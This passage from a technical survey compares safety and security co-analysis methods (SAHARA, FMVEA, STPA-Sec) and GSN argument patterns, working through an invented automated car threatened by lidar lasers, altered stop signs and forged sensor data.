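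### Where the ratings are weak

*strideSEA* (2025) lists three limits of SAHARA: it applies only to cars, it rates impact qualitatively, and it does not recommend security controls. The last matters most for a safety case. A level of 7 might persuade the makers to add three countermeasures against the sticker threat, but if all three authenticated messages, the car would be as vulnerable as before, because the sticker sends no message. Other researchers later extended SAHARA with DREAD, a threat-scoring scheme, to rank threats by risk, but a better ranking still would not show which protection to choose.

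Chockalingam and colleagues go further and say that SAHARA only identifies risks, without analysing or evaluating them. That seems harsh, since they themselves describe the method as rating every threat and assigning it a level, which is at least a coarse estimate of risk. Their verdict is easier to accept for evaluation, which means comparing a risk with a criterion to decide whether it is acceptable. A safety case needs that decision, and a security level alone does not provide it.

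The ratings also rest on expert judgement. If two analysts disagree by one grade on R and one grade on K, their levels on the makers' scale can differ by two. They can check their grades against a description of how the attack would proceed. An attack tree, which is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it, can provide this description. *ACTISM* (2024) notes that an earlier automotive study using STRIDE and SAHARA did no attack modelling. Without it, analysts estimate R and K with no written account of the attack's steps.

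Even careful estimates become outdated. *ACTISM* puts the life cycle of automotive systems at 10 to 20 years or more, long enough for attacks to appear that nobody considered in the first assessment. A maker who rated the laser at level 3 during design and never reviewed the rating would still have a 3 on file when the ready-made device went on sale. Makers can avoid this by recording the reason for each rating, for example that no suitable equipment is on general sale, and reviewing the rating when the reason stops being true. In a GSN diagram, that reason could appear as an assumption, where an assessor can see it.

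Both attacks on the car are also hard to classify with STRIDE, whose categories work best where a sender passes data to a receiver. When light travels from a sign to a camera, no sender can prove its identity, and the car has no original version of the sign to compare it with to check for tampering. Analysts can still draw the light as a data flow from the street to the camera. The laser then fits under spoofing and the sticker, less neatly, under tampering. But an analyst who starts from a diagram of the car's electronics may leave out this flow and so never list or rate the attacks.

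### SAHARA and the later standard

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, gave the car industry a common framework for rating threats. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a TARA that combines an attack's feasibility with its impact to give a risk level of up to 5. SAHARA's R and K resemble the feasibility rating, and T resembles impact. The clearest difference is that the standard considers impact under four separate headings: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The leak of the passenger's location can therefore count as serious for privacy without anyone having to place it on a single scale. It could still receive a low safety rating, so the problem of the former partner remains.

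Companies still have to choose how to rate attack feasibility, and some adapt older schemes. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), who assess products against the standard, met a variety of threat-modelling approaches. Their paper, *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, describes how to use HEAVENS threat levels for the feasibility rating. A team could try the same with SAHARA's R and K, but would have to justify the conversion.

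SAHARA's link between the HARA and the threat analysis has lasted better than its security level. According to *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022), engineers at Bosch proposed deriving parts of the TARA from HARA results. The paper's own method does the same, using STRIDE as SAHARA does. In *When Cyber Threats Become Safety Failures* (2026), the electronics firm Hitex advertised a trade article on linking the HARA and the TARA through shared interfaces, again with a battery management system as the example. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) pairs the TARA with STRIDE and CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns.

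AVL (2025), the company where two of SAHARA's authors worked, now describes its vehicle security work in terms of the TARA. It reports that engineers once analysed only selected components, but that every control unit and subsystem now needs continuous risk assessment, which static spreadsheets can no longer handle. Papers from 2024 and 2025 mention SAHARA mainly as earlier work to improve on. This suggests that SAHARA is now more an influence than a working tool, although a company could still use it internally for a first pass over a new design.

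## How does FMVEA treat vulnerabilities like failure modes?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components, whereas SAHARA starts from what a whole function can do wrong in traffic. Engineers list the components, ask how each one could fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the system. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) dates the technique to the American military in 1949 and credits Ford with adapting it for cars. Engineers record the results in a table. According to *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018), the table's usual columns are function, failure mode, effect, cause, severity, occurrence, detection and a risk priority number, which is used to rank the rows.

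Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) adds attacks to the table used in failure mode and effects analysis. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2014), Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues matched each step in a failure with a step in an attack. Their example is a factory stand for testing engines. Its measuring devices exchange data with a local console and, over the mobile phone network, with a remote maintenance system.

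| Ordinary FMEA | Counterpart in FMVEA | Example from the test stand |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | Vulnerability | The console cannot verify which device it is talking to. |
| Random event that sets off the failure | Threat agent | An insider |
| Failure mode | Threat mode | The insider poses as a measuring device. |
| Failure effect | Threat effect | The insider intercepts a change of settings and confirms it to the console. |
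| Failure frequency | Attack probability | 8, on a scale from 4 to 12 |

Analysts examine one component at a time. They identify its failure modes and threat modes separately, using STRIDE to suggest the threat modes, and then trace the effects and causes of both. In the example, a device that never received its new settings might run the wrong measuring cycle while the stand tilts the engine, which could destroy both. Schmittner and colleagues therefore rated the effect catastrophic.

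Ordinary FMEA has no close equivalent to the threat agent, because a random event has no motive. The paper lists hackers, criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders, and leaves out viruses. It treats a vulnerability that nobody would exploit as a negligible risk.

### How the scores work

Schmittner and colleagues estimate attack probability from four ratings, two for the attacker and two for the system.

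| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Opportunity target | Mildly interested | Main target |
| Capabilities | Low | Medium | High |
| Reachability | No network | Private network | Public network |
| Unusualness | Restricted | Commercially available | Standard |

The unusualness scale is reversed, where a 3 means a standard component that attackers probably know well. The attack probability is the sum of the four ratings and ranges from 4 to 12. It is only a score, so an attack rated 12 is not necessarily three times as likely as one rated 4.

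On the test stand, an insider gets 3 for motivation but only 1 for capabilities, because insiders know the plant but may have no experience of hacking. A hacker gets 1 for motivation and 2 for capabilities. The local connection gets 2 for reachability and the mobile link gets 3, and both get 2 for unusualness. Intercepting the settings requires the local connection, so the ratings add up to 8 for the insider and 7 for the hacker. That gap looks too small. The attack takes physical access, which the insider already has and the hacker would have to gain, but the reachability rating describes the system and is the same for both.

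An attacker could also pose as a device over the mobile link and collect login details. The paper gives this attack a probability score of 9 for the insider, although it rates the immediate effect as insignificant. Ranking by probability alone would therefore put it above the attack that could destroy the stand. The paper lists severity beside probability but doesn't combine them.

In the same year, Schmittner and other co-authors applied FMVEA to intelligent and cooperative vehicles, which exchange data with each other and with the roadside. Chockalingam and colleagues describe this version, which uses the example of a telematics control unit, the box that connects a car to outside networks. The method multiplies the severity rating by the failure or attack probability to give a risk number. If the four severity classes on the test stand are numbered 1 to 4, the insider's two attacks get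 4 × 8 = 32 for the settings and 1 × 9 = 9 for the login details, which is a sensible order.

Schmittner returned to cooperative traffic with Langer, Bonitz and colleagues (2020). *Automated Right of Way for Emergency Vehicles in C-ITS* examines ambulances and fire engines that request a green light by radio. The team analysed the steps of a process instead of components. They rated likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the three, though they acknowledged that other engineers have reservations about multiplying such ratings. They could often give only a range, partly because the harm from a false message depends on how many vehicles react to it automatically. They considered only cyberattacks, so they left out the steps in which the vehicle drives up to the junction and crosses it, which is when an attack with a laser or a sticker would take effect.

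### The invented car, component by component

The automated car's perception chain consists of the lidar, the camera, the classifier that identifies signs, and the fusion software, the part of the planning software that combines the sensors' data. The table below has one accidental row and one attack row for each. All figures are invented. Severity runs from 1 (insignificant) to 4 (catastrophic). Every attack comes from the same agent, who scores 5 for having made the car service a main target (3) and having medium capabilities (2). Each attack's sum adds reachability and then unusualness to that 5. FMVEA has no such scale for accidental failures, so the makers used their judgement to score them between 4 and 12.

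| Component | Cause | Effect on the car | Severity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Worn receiver | Misses an obstacle, but the radar reports it | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Lidar | Laser pulses from the roadside | Misses an obstacle, but the radar reports it | 2 | 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 | 16 |
| Camera | Dirt on the lens | Cannot see signs and stops in the road | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Camera | Strong light aimed at the lens | Cannot see signs and stops in the road | 3 | 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 | 27 |
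| Sign classifier | Memory fault corrupts the stored model | Misreads a stop sign and enters the junction | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Sign classifier | Sticker on a stop sign | Misreads a stop sign and enters the junction | 4 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 28 |
| Fusion | Software mistake pairs readings from different moments | Drops a real obstacle and fails to stop | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Fusion | Intruder sends forged obstacle data | Drops a real obstacle and fails to stop | 4 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 32 |

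The camera is a standard part, the lidar is on general sale, and the makers wrote the classifier and the fusion software themselves. An intruder can reach the fusion software through the private network that delivers updates. No network leads from the street to the sensors, so the three attacks through the physical scene get the lowest reachability on the printed scale. Anyone on the pavement can put a sticker on a sign, but this attack gets a lower probability than breaking into the car's computers.

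The makers could reasonably depart from the printed scale. Schmittner and colleagues give the mobile link a 3 because a wireless connection is open to the public. The light that reaches a camera is just as open to the public. If all three attacks through the scene also get a 3, the risk number rises from 28 to 36 for the sticker, from 27 to 33 for the strong light and from 16 to 20 for the laser. The forged data stays at 32 and falls from first place to third.

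The capabilities rating is harder to repair, because it describes the attacker's skill instead of the skill that the attack requires. As long as only experts can find a working sticker pattern, an expert who has made the car service a main target gets 6, so the sticker's probability on the printed scale is 8. Once somebody publishes the pattern, a passer-by with a printed copy, little skill and no special interest in the cars gets 2, so the probability is 4, the lowest that the method allows. If analysts keep the higher score, the probability stays at 8, although many more people could now carry out the attack. Under SAHARA, publishing the pattern raises the level.

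Dirt on the lens ranks second in the table only because the makers scored failures from 4 to 12. If they had used 1 to 9 and moved every failure down by three, the dirt would get 3 × 7 = 21 and rank fourth, although cars would get dirty just as often. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the attack score against failure rates. They cite an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro put three decoy industrial systems on the internet and counted 39 targeted attacks in 28 days. Such counts could eventually give the scores a factual basis, but they advise taking current figures "with a pinch of salt". For now, engineers can compare attack rows with each other, but the risk numbers don't justify ranking an attack above or below a failure.

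### What a list of components finds

Even when the scores are doubtful, filling in the table makes analysts consider an attack on every component. An analyst drawing a STRIDE diagram can easily leave out the light between a sign and the camera, but one filling in an FMVEA table finds the camera on the parts list and has to ask what an attacker could do to it. The company's safety engineers already keep FMEA tables, so they don't need a new kind of document.

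In *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos applied several combined safety and security methods to a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together and share speed commands by radio. They judged FMVEA easy to use because many industries know FMEA. They also expected different teams to reach similar results with it, but did not test this by having several teams repeat the analysis.

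Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, recorded the hours they spent on each activity when they applied three methods to a three-metre model boat. FMVEA took 55 hours, CHASSIS, a method that works from descriptions of how people use and misuse a system, took 82.5, and a version of STPA-Sec took 105. These totals overstate how much less work FMVEA takes, because the FMVEA analysis concentrated on the boat's central computer and its list of activities has no step for finding protections, which took 23 of the 105 hours for STPA-Sec. FMVEA mostly found problems in single components, such as a lost connection or a jammed radio link.

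To fill in the effects column, engineers also need to know how a fault spreads. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, simulated 13 realistic faults in an e-bike system, and five did not have the outcome the engineers expected. In a car, the effect also depends on the traffic situation. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* describes the difficulty, for driverless vehicles, of finding a complete, or at least representative, set of scenes in which to examine the effects. FMVEA has a column for the state of the system, such as normal operation or a change of settings. Analysts could use it for traffic scenes as well, but they would still have to choose the scenes.

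### Attacks on several components at once

Each row of the table has one cause. Schmittner and colleagues name this as a general limitation of FMEA and warn that their method could overlook attacks with several stages. The car's table therefore, like SAHARA, does not rate an attack that defeats the lidar and the radar together. Both lidar rows have severity 2 because the radar still reports the obstacle.

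In *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, Fockel, Schubert and colleagues analyse a similar case in a driving system that may operate only on motorways. The system works out its position once from the vehicle's sensors and once from satellite navigation, and rejects the result if the two differ too much. One false position therefore does no harm, but two that roughly agree can pass the check. The team uses fault trees, diagrams that trace a hazard back to its causes. An AND gate in the tree passes on an error only if both inputs are wrong. Their software builds the trees from a model of the system and the hazards and threats that engineers attach to it. Engineers can then search the tree for the smallest combinations of failures and attacks that would cause a hazard.

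FMVEA analysts could add rows for pairs of components, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Four components make 6 pairs and twenty make 190, and groups of three would add more. The team would need another analysis, such as a fault tree, to identify which pairs matter. Schmittner and colleagues suggest combining their method with fault trees and attack trees.

A shared table also does not make the two disciplines work together. Chockalingam and colleagues class FMVEA as non-sequential because safety and security results go into the same table in no fixed order. Torkildson and colleagues found that analysts can fill in the safety and security rows independently and so miss how they affect each other. In the camera rows, for example, an attacker can use a strong light to trigger the stop that a safety engineer chose for a dirty lens.

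### When nothing has failed

The sticker row has no useful entry for the vulnerability column, and better scores would not fix that. FMEA lists the cause of an item's failure, and FMVEA instead lists the weakness in the hardware, software or network that the attacker exploited. The sticker damages nothing, and the program runs as its developers wrote it. The classifier gives a wrong answer because it applies what it learned in training to a picture unlike its training examples. The makers can write "sensitive to unusual patterns" in the column, but that only restates the effect and identifies no part to replace or line of code to correct.

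Dirt on a sign can cause the same error by chance, but an engineer looking for accidental classifier failures would more likely think of the memory fault in the table, a conventional failure with a conventional remedy.

Published applications of FMVEA give little guidance on machine-learning classifiers. Chockalingam and colleagues list applications to a telematics unit, an over-the-air software update system, an engine test stand and a train control system, none of which is such a classifier. The boat in the 2018 comparison did not yet have the sensors and functions to track other objects. Torkildson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that none of their three methods would be sufficient for a system that learns, and called for continuous verification. They based this conclusion on reasoning, not on the results of their trial.

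Work from 2025 does not close the gap. Bombarda and colleagues modelled faults but not attacks. VDA (2025), the German car industry's association, lists FMEA, TARA and SOTIF as separate methods in its guide to risk analysis. SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has failed, such as a camera's limits in low sun. The altered stop sign concerns all three methods, so a company that gives each method to a different team has to decide which team records the sticker in its table.

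## How does STPA-Sec find attacks from the control structure?

An altered stop sign doesn't fit well in an FMVEA table because nothing in the car has failed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) handles this case better because analysts start from commands instead of parts. They ask which commands would be dangerous in which situations, and then how the system could issue them even when every part works. STPA-Sec extends the method to deliberate attacks.

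STPA builds on STAMP, an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson of MIT. Older models treat an accident as a chain of events that starts when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, in which the system goes outside the limits that should have kept it safe. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* describes a hierarchy of controllers, each of which constrains the level below. A controller also has a process model, which is its current picture of what it controls. If that picture is wrong, a controller that is working correctly can issue a harmful command. A missile crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy may shoot it down with a missile that works perfectly, whether the mistake came from a faulty instrument or from someone deceiving them.

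### From losses to unsafe commands

STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the automated car, the losses might be death or injury, damage to property, interrupted service and the exposure of private information. The first two can result from the hazards already on the list, failing to stop and braking hard without cause. Including the exposure of private information adds another hazard, the leak of a passenger's location.

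The analysts then draw the control structure. At the top, the company's operations centre sends cars out, updates their software and can withdraw them from service. Below it, the planning software commands the brakes, steering and motor, which move the car through the street. The lidar, radar and camera send feedback about the street up to the planning software, which sends logs up to the operations centre. The drawing shows functions rather than hardware, so the makers can produce it before they have chosen a lidar or designed the car's network.

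In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. The command to brake could be unsafe in these main ways:

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The software does not command braking when an obstacle is ahead. | Failing to stop |
| Provided when it should not be | The software commands hard braking on a clear road. | Braking without cause |
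| Provided too late | The software commands braking when the obstacle is already too close. | Failing to stop |
| Stopped too soon | The software releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the obstacle. | Failing to stop |

Each entry has to name the situation, because not braking is harmless on an empty road. Some entries also need a number, such as the distance at which braking is "too late". Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and takes half a second to react. It covers 7 metres before the brakes act and another 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16 metres while it slows, so "too late" means any command given less than 23 metres from a stationary obstacle. At this speed, an attack lasting one second can cause a collision. If somebody hides a stationary lorry from the car for one second when it is 30 metres away, the car has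 16 metres left when the lorry reappears. It uses 7 of them to react and hits the lorry at about 33 km/h.

Analysts can list the situations systematically so that they miss fewer of them. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, did this for the model boat on which Torkildson and Li had earlier tried FMVEA. They listed every combination of values that the boat's process variables could take, and for each one they asked whether a command would be unsafe if given, withheld, mistimed, or set too high or too low. For the car, three yes-or-no variables (an obstacle ahead, a wet road, a vehicle close behind) make eight situations. Applying the table's four rows to each situation gives 32 questions about one command.

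The last step is to look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe control action and to write requirements that would prevent them. Torkildson and colleagues describe STPA-Sec as doing the security analysis during this search, after the analysts have finished the other three steps.

### No braking, and no intruder

The first row of the table gives the unsafe control action "braking not provided when an obstacle is ahead". The planning software could have the wrong rules, for instance if its programmers told it to ignore all stationary objects. It could also have the right rules and a false process model. An engineer thinking only of accidents might attribute the false picture to mud on the lidar or a delayed message. An engineer who also considers attacks would add an intruder who forges obstacle data on the car's network, and then the laser at the roadside. The laser scenario runs as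 follows:

1. A lorry stands still in the car's lane. Somebody aims laser pulses at the lidar, which loses the points that belong to the lorry.
2. The lidar sends its remaining points to the planning software. The message is genuine and passes every check, because these are the points that the lidar recorded.
3. The radar reports a stationary echo. The makers have told the software to give such echoes little weight, because bridges and manhole covers also produce them.
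4. The software's process model now shows a clear lane.
5. The software follows its rules and does not command braking.

The analysts reach this scenario even though no component has failed, nobody has entered the car's computers and the software has behaved as specified. They ask how the process model could be false, and the control structure shows the lidar's view of the street as one of the model's inputs. The same question leads them to the sticker attack. Here the unsafe control action is "stopping not commanded at a stop sign", and the process model is false because the classifier has reported a different sign.

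The makers can then require the car to slow down if the radar reports something within the stopping distance and the lidar does not, until the two agree. Because this is a new command, the analysts repeat the third step for it, where they would find that a manhole cover could now slow the car unnecessarily.

The same questions apply one level up, at the operations centre, which should withdraw the cars if several of them nearly hit something at the same junction. But each car's log shows a clear lane and a healthy lidar, so the staff also have a false process model. The second requirement is therefore that the cars must report every disagreement between the lidar and the radar. SAHARA and FMVEA lead analysts to the staff and their logs less directly, because SAHARA's threat list follows the data flows in the design and FMVEA's table follows the components.

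### Why the analysis starts from losses

Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security* as a top-down analysis for a team of security, operations and domain experts. They wanted to shift attention from threats as the immediate cause of a loss to the system structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state. In the scenario above, the vulnerable state is a process model that shows a clear lane when there is a lorry in it, and the laser is one way to produce that state.

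This order is practical because the car's makers can agree on four losses in an afternoon, whereas the list of possible attackers and techniques is long and changes every year. Each hazard, unsafe command and scenario also traces back to a loss, so a reviewer can see why it is there and look for gaps. A requirement that protects the process model may also work against attacks that nobody has thought of. For example, the rule about disagreeing sensors would help against the laser, another trick that blinds the lidar, or mud.

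In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security. She argues that security is about more than protecting information and keeping intruders out. The laser attack supports her argument, since its operator never tries to get in.

The source of a disruption matters when engineers choose a control, and STPA-Sec is weak here because it holds that the source hardly matters once they control the vulnerable state. If they consider only mud, a second lidar of the same type on the other side of the roof is a reasonable control, because mud seldom covers both at once. But an attacker with a laser who learns of the second lidar can bring a second laser. To judge whether a protection will hold, engineers still need to know what an attacker can do, and they cannot learn this from the analysis of losses and commands.

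### Finding the intentional causes

The main criticism of STPA-Sec is that it helps least in the fourth step, where security comes in. The first three steps give analysts definite questions to answer, but in the fourth they have to imagine how somebody might cause an unsafe command on purpose, with little guidance from the original method. A safety engineer with no security training could fill in the whole table for the brake command without thinking of a laser attack.

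In 2016, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid car, reported several limitations in the security extension and proposed improvements. Torkildson and colleagues later used guide words from that work, which are short prompts for the fourth step. They include tampered feedback, injection of a manipulated control algorithm, and intentional congestion of a feedback path. For the automated car, these would suggest false sensor data, an altered software update and a flood of messages that delays the lidar's reports. "Tampered feedback" would lead the analyst to the laser attack only if they take the feedback path to begin in the street. If they take it to begin at the lidar's output socket, the prompt leads only to forged messages.

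Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, conclude from the 2016 study that the top-down approach was most useful in the concept phase, when engineers are still deciding what the system should do. They also conclude that it could not by itself meet all the needs of joint assurance.

*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) proposes a single analysis for safety and security, aimed at systems such as power grids and water networks. It addresses two gaps in STPA-Sec, which lacks categories for losses unrelated to safety and lacks guidance on causes that come from security.

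Confidentiality shows why the first gap matters. The makers of the car listed the exposure of private information as a loss, so their hazards include the leak of a passenger's location, but they still have trouble finding its causes. The planning software does not need the passenger's name to steer or brake, so the control structure may omit both the name and the server that stores it. Torkildson and colleagues had the same difficulty with the boat, where encryption seemed to matter only for logging data and not for control. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* describes a similar problem and proposes a variant, STPA-DFSec, in which analysts follow the flow of data. It compares the variant with STPA-Sec on a digital vehicle key, which is a good test because a thief who copies the key has stolen information before any command goes wrong.

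STPA-Sec also doesn't rate the attacks it finds. Analysts learn that a laser could lead to a missing brake command, but not whether defending against it deserves more money than keeping intruders off the network. A carmaker therefore still needs the HARA to assign ASILs and a threat analysis to judge how feasible each attack is. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and Wang, 2026) combines STPA with the HARA at the level of the whole vehicle.

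### From unsafe commands to GSN goals

STPA results and safety cases are both hierarchical, and Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani used this to turn an analysis into a GSN diagram almost entry by entry. Their example is a train door controller. The car's column below applies the same scheme to the laser.

| STPA result | Place in the GSN argument | Train door | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Goal under the top goal | The door closes on a person in the doorway. | The car fails to stop when it should. |
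| Control structure | Context | Controller, door motor, door, sensors for the door and for people | Operations centre, planning software, brakes, car in the street, sensors |
| Unsafe control action | Goal under the hazard | The controller does not command the door to open when someone is in the doorway. | The software does not command braking when an obstacle is ahead. |
| Scenario | Goal under the unsafe control action | The sensor does not detect the person. | A laser hides a lorry from the lidar. |
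| Requirement | Goal still without evidence | The chance of sensor failure stays below 0.01 a year, and the system monitors the sensor. | The car slows down when the lidar and the radar disagree about an obstacle. |

Each goal is a claim that the design deals with the entry in the table. The bottom row has a hollow diamond because STPA produces requirements but doesn't prove that anyone has met them. That proof has to come from elsewhere, such as tests in which the makers remove the lorry's points from the lidar data and check that the car slows.

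The train door's sensor requirements address accidental failures, so they would not protect a car's lidar from an attacker. The lidar could meet both requirements, failing less than once in a hundred years and reporting a healthy status to a monitor, while a laser hides the lorry from it. An assessor who found those two requirements under the car's laser scenario should reject the argument, even though every box in the diagram would have something under it.

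GSN also makes the analysis's assumptions explicit. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani attach an assumption to nearly every stage. They assume that the control structure gives analysts what they need to find the unsafe commands, and that verifying the requirements for each scenario deals with all the causes. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with their own remark that analysts commonly miss scenarios, causes and requirements in the fourth step, and it is the one most likely to be false when there is an attacker. Including it in the diagram is still better than leaving it out, because an assessor can then ask who searched for attacks and with what prompts.

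The paper generalises the structure into a template for any system and names size as its main drawback. The door controller alone has 13 unsafe control actions and three further commands that become unsafe if they are not carried out. These lead to dozens of scenarios, and so dozens of diagrams. An automated car has far more commands than a train door, and adding intentional causes lengthens the list of scenarios for each command.

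### How the methods compare

Supporters of STPA say that it finds more than older methods do. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani cite the STPA handbook's account of a study in which STPA found every scenario that the traditional analyses had found, and others besides. The result is encouraging, but Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote the handbook, also developed the method, and the extra scenarios are useful only if they could really happen.

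Torkildson and colleagues give the most detailed figures on security. They began with six losses for the boat, including collision, sinking and loss of information, and four control actions, which govern its position, speed, course and access to its systems. They analysed the boat with STPA-Sec, then added five threat-modelling techniques one at a time and counted the threats each revealed.

| Technique added to STPA-Sec | Additional threats found |
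|---|---|
| Data flow diagrams | 5 |
| Misuse cases (descriptions of how someone could abuse a function) | 2 |
| Attack trees | 1 |
| BPMN (diagrams of business processes) | 1 |
| STS-ml (models of how people and services depend on each other) | 0 |

Most of the five threats from the data flow diagrams concerned missing encryption between components. This is consistent with the complaint that control loops don't show data that plays no part in control. The researchers then did the security analysis before the safety analysis, reversing the usual order. They identified four more links that needed secure communication, such as those between the video cameras and the controllers, and concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks.

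The numbers are small and the study design is weak. The researchers had already analysed the same boat once, so some of the gain may come from knowing it better. They don't say how many threats STPA-Sec found on its own, so five more could be a large improvement or a minor one. The four links are places where an attack might cause an unsafe command, not four new unsafe commands. All four concern messages, so securing them would not help against the sticker.

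A controlled comparison would give the same system to several teams of similar experience, assign the methods at random and have outsiders judge the lists of threats. Neither the boat studies nor the digital key comparison was done this way. The hours recorded in the earlier boat study come from a single group that did all the analyses.

Johnson and Kelly's short review compares the practical strengths and weaknesses of the combined methods. They say the STPA family has the advantage of familiarity, because engineers who already use STPA can just add the security steps. This helps only companies that use STPA, and Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani say that STPA has a reputation for complexity. Johnson and Kelly say SAHARA brings both disciplines together but takes a lot of time and assumes that everyone present is competent. Combined fault and attack trees have a clear meaning, but engineers find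 it hard to represent dependencies in them and may identify the wrong attack paths. Johnson and Kelly also say that no combined method had become widely adopted.

Once a system is in use, several major security patches can arrive in less time than it takes to repeat the analysis. This is a problem for all of these methods, though STPA's hierarchy may reduce it a little. If a supplier changes the lidar's software, the makers can look up which scenarios depend on the lidar's feedback and repeat only those. But if someone discovers a new kind of attack, the makers have to search the whole control structure again for places where it could produce a false process model.

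## Which argument patterns exist for claims about attacks?

SAHARA, FMVEA and STPA-Sec each produce a list of attacks. A safety case also needs an argument that the system is acceptably safe from them. These arguments are much the same across systems, so engineers write the common structure once as an argument pattern, with placeholders for each system's details.

Reusing argument patterns can save a lot of work. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) cites an air traffic control system whose assurance case may run to over 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. For ordinary software safety, Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* collects patterns for the claims that a reader would expect in any software safety case. Patterns for claims about attacks are newer and more scattered.

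### Writing and filling in a pattern

In GSN, an author puts a placeholder in curly brackets, as in "{System} is acceptably safe", and draws a small triangle under the node to show that the placeholder still needs a concrete value. A hollow diamond means, as usual, that a goal still needs an argument, and a node can carry both marks. A label on an arrow gives the number of copies needed of the node below it. An optional arrow leads to a branch that engineers may leave out, and a solid diamond marks a choice, for example between three kinds of evidence.

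Engineers fill in, or instantiate, the pattern by replacing each placeholder, copying the repeated nodes, making the choices and removing the triangles. Then they attach evidence to the lowest goals or leave the hollow diamonds in place.

### The basic attack pattern

The pattern below combines nodes that recur in published work on attacks. The right-hand column applies it to one threat to the invented automated car, an intruder who sends forged obstacle data over the car's internal network.

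| Node | Text in the pattern | Filled in for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | {System} is acceptably safe from the identified threats. | The car is acceptably safe from the identified threats. |
| Attacker context | {Attacker}: access, skills and equipment | An outsider with basic security knowledge, standard tools and public information |
| Attacker assumption | Nobody more capable than {attacker} will attack {system}. | Nobody more capable than this outsider will attack the car. |
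| List context | {Threat list} | The threat list for the current software version |
| Strategy | Argument over each threat in {threat list} | Argument over each threat in that list |
| Completeness goal | {Threat list} is sufficiently complete. | The car's threat list is sufficiently complete. |
| Completeness evidence | {Review of the list} | Report of a separate team that looked for further threats |
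| Threat goal, one for each threat | The risk of harm from {threat} is acceptably low. | The risk of harm from forged obstacle data is acceptably low. |
| Control goal, one or more for each threat | {Control} works against {threat} when {attacker} tries to defeat it. | Message authentication keeps forged obstacle data out of the planning software when the outsider tries to get round it. |
| Control evidence | {Test of the control} | Report of a penetration test, in which hired testers attacked the network |

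The makers could place this under the top goal of the car's small safety argument, beside the argument over hazards. It grows from ten nodes to 67 when there are twelve threats, two controls for each threat and one piece of evidence for each control.

The top goal covers only "identified" threats, so a team that identifies fewer threats has less to argue. The completeness goal removes this advantage by requiring the team to argue that its list of threats is complete.

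The argument needs two nodes for the attacker, a context that describes the attacker and an assumption that makes a prediction. The context determines what the tests have to imitate. The assumption could be false, and an assessor may want to reject it for a car that a hostile state might attack. The control goal also mentions the attacker, which rules out some evidence that would satisfy an ordinary safety argument, such as a test of a checksum against random corruption.

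A pattern that Zeroual and others wrote for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, handles completeness differently. Its 22 nodes, reproduced by Odu and colleagues, lead from the system's security requirements, through the protection of assets and the design phase, to one goal for each threat to the architecture. An assumption, which needs no support, states that all relevant threats have been identified. This claim would be better as a goal, because the list of attacks is the part most likely to be wrong.

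### Threat goals from a checklist

STRIDE can supply the threat goals before anyone has designed the system in detail. In *Security Analysis of Safety Patterns*, Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner (2013) applied it to standard safety designs, such as a pair of processors in which one takes over when the other fails. For each design they listed the threats to its parts and data flows, then sorted them by whether a successful attack would change the system's output, force the system into a safe state, or leave it working normally. The attacks that could change the output became goals in a GSN diagram, none of them yet supported by evidence.

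They then filled in one diagram for a device that protects an electrical substation from excess voltage. They kept the goals that turned out not to apply and recorded why, for instance that the fault detector is wired directly to the processors and an attacker cannot physically reach it. A later reader can therefore tell a threat that the team ruled out from one it never considered. The diagrams can also include combinations of attacks that are harmless individually. The basic pattern covers such a combination only if somebody lists it as a separate threat.

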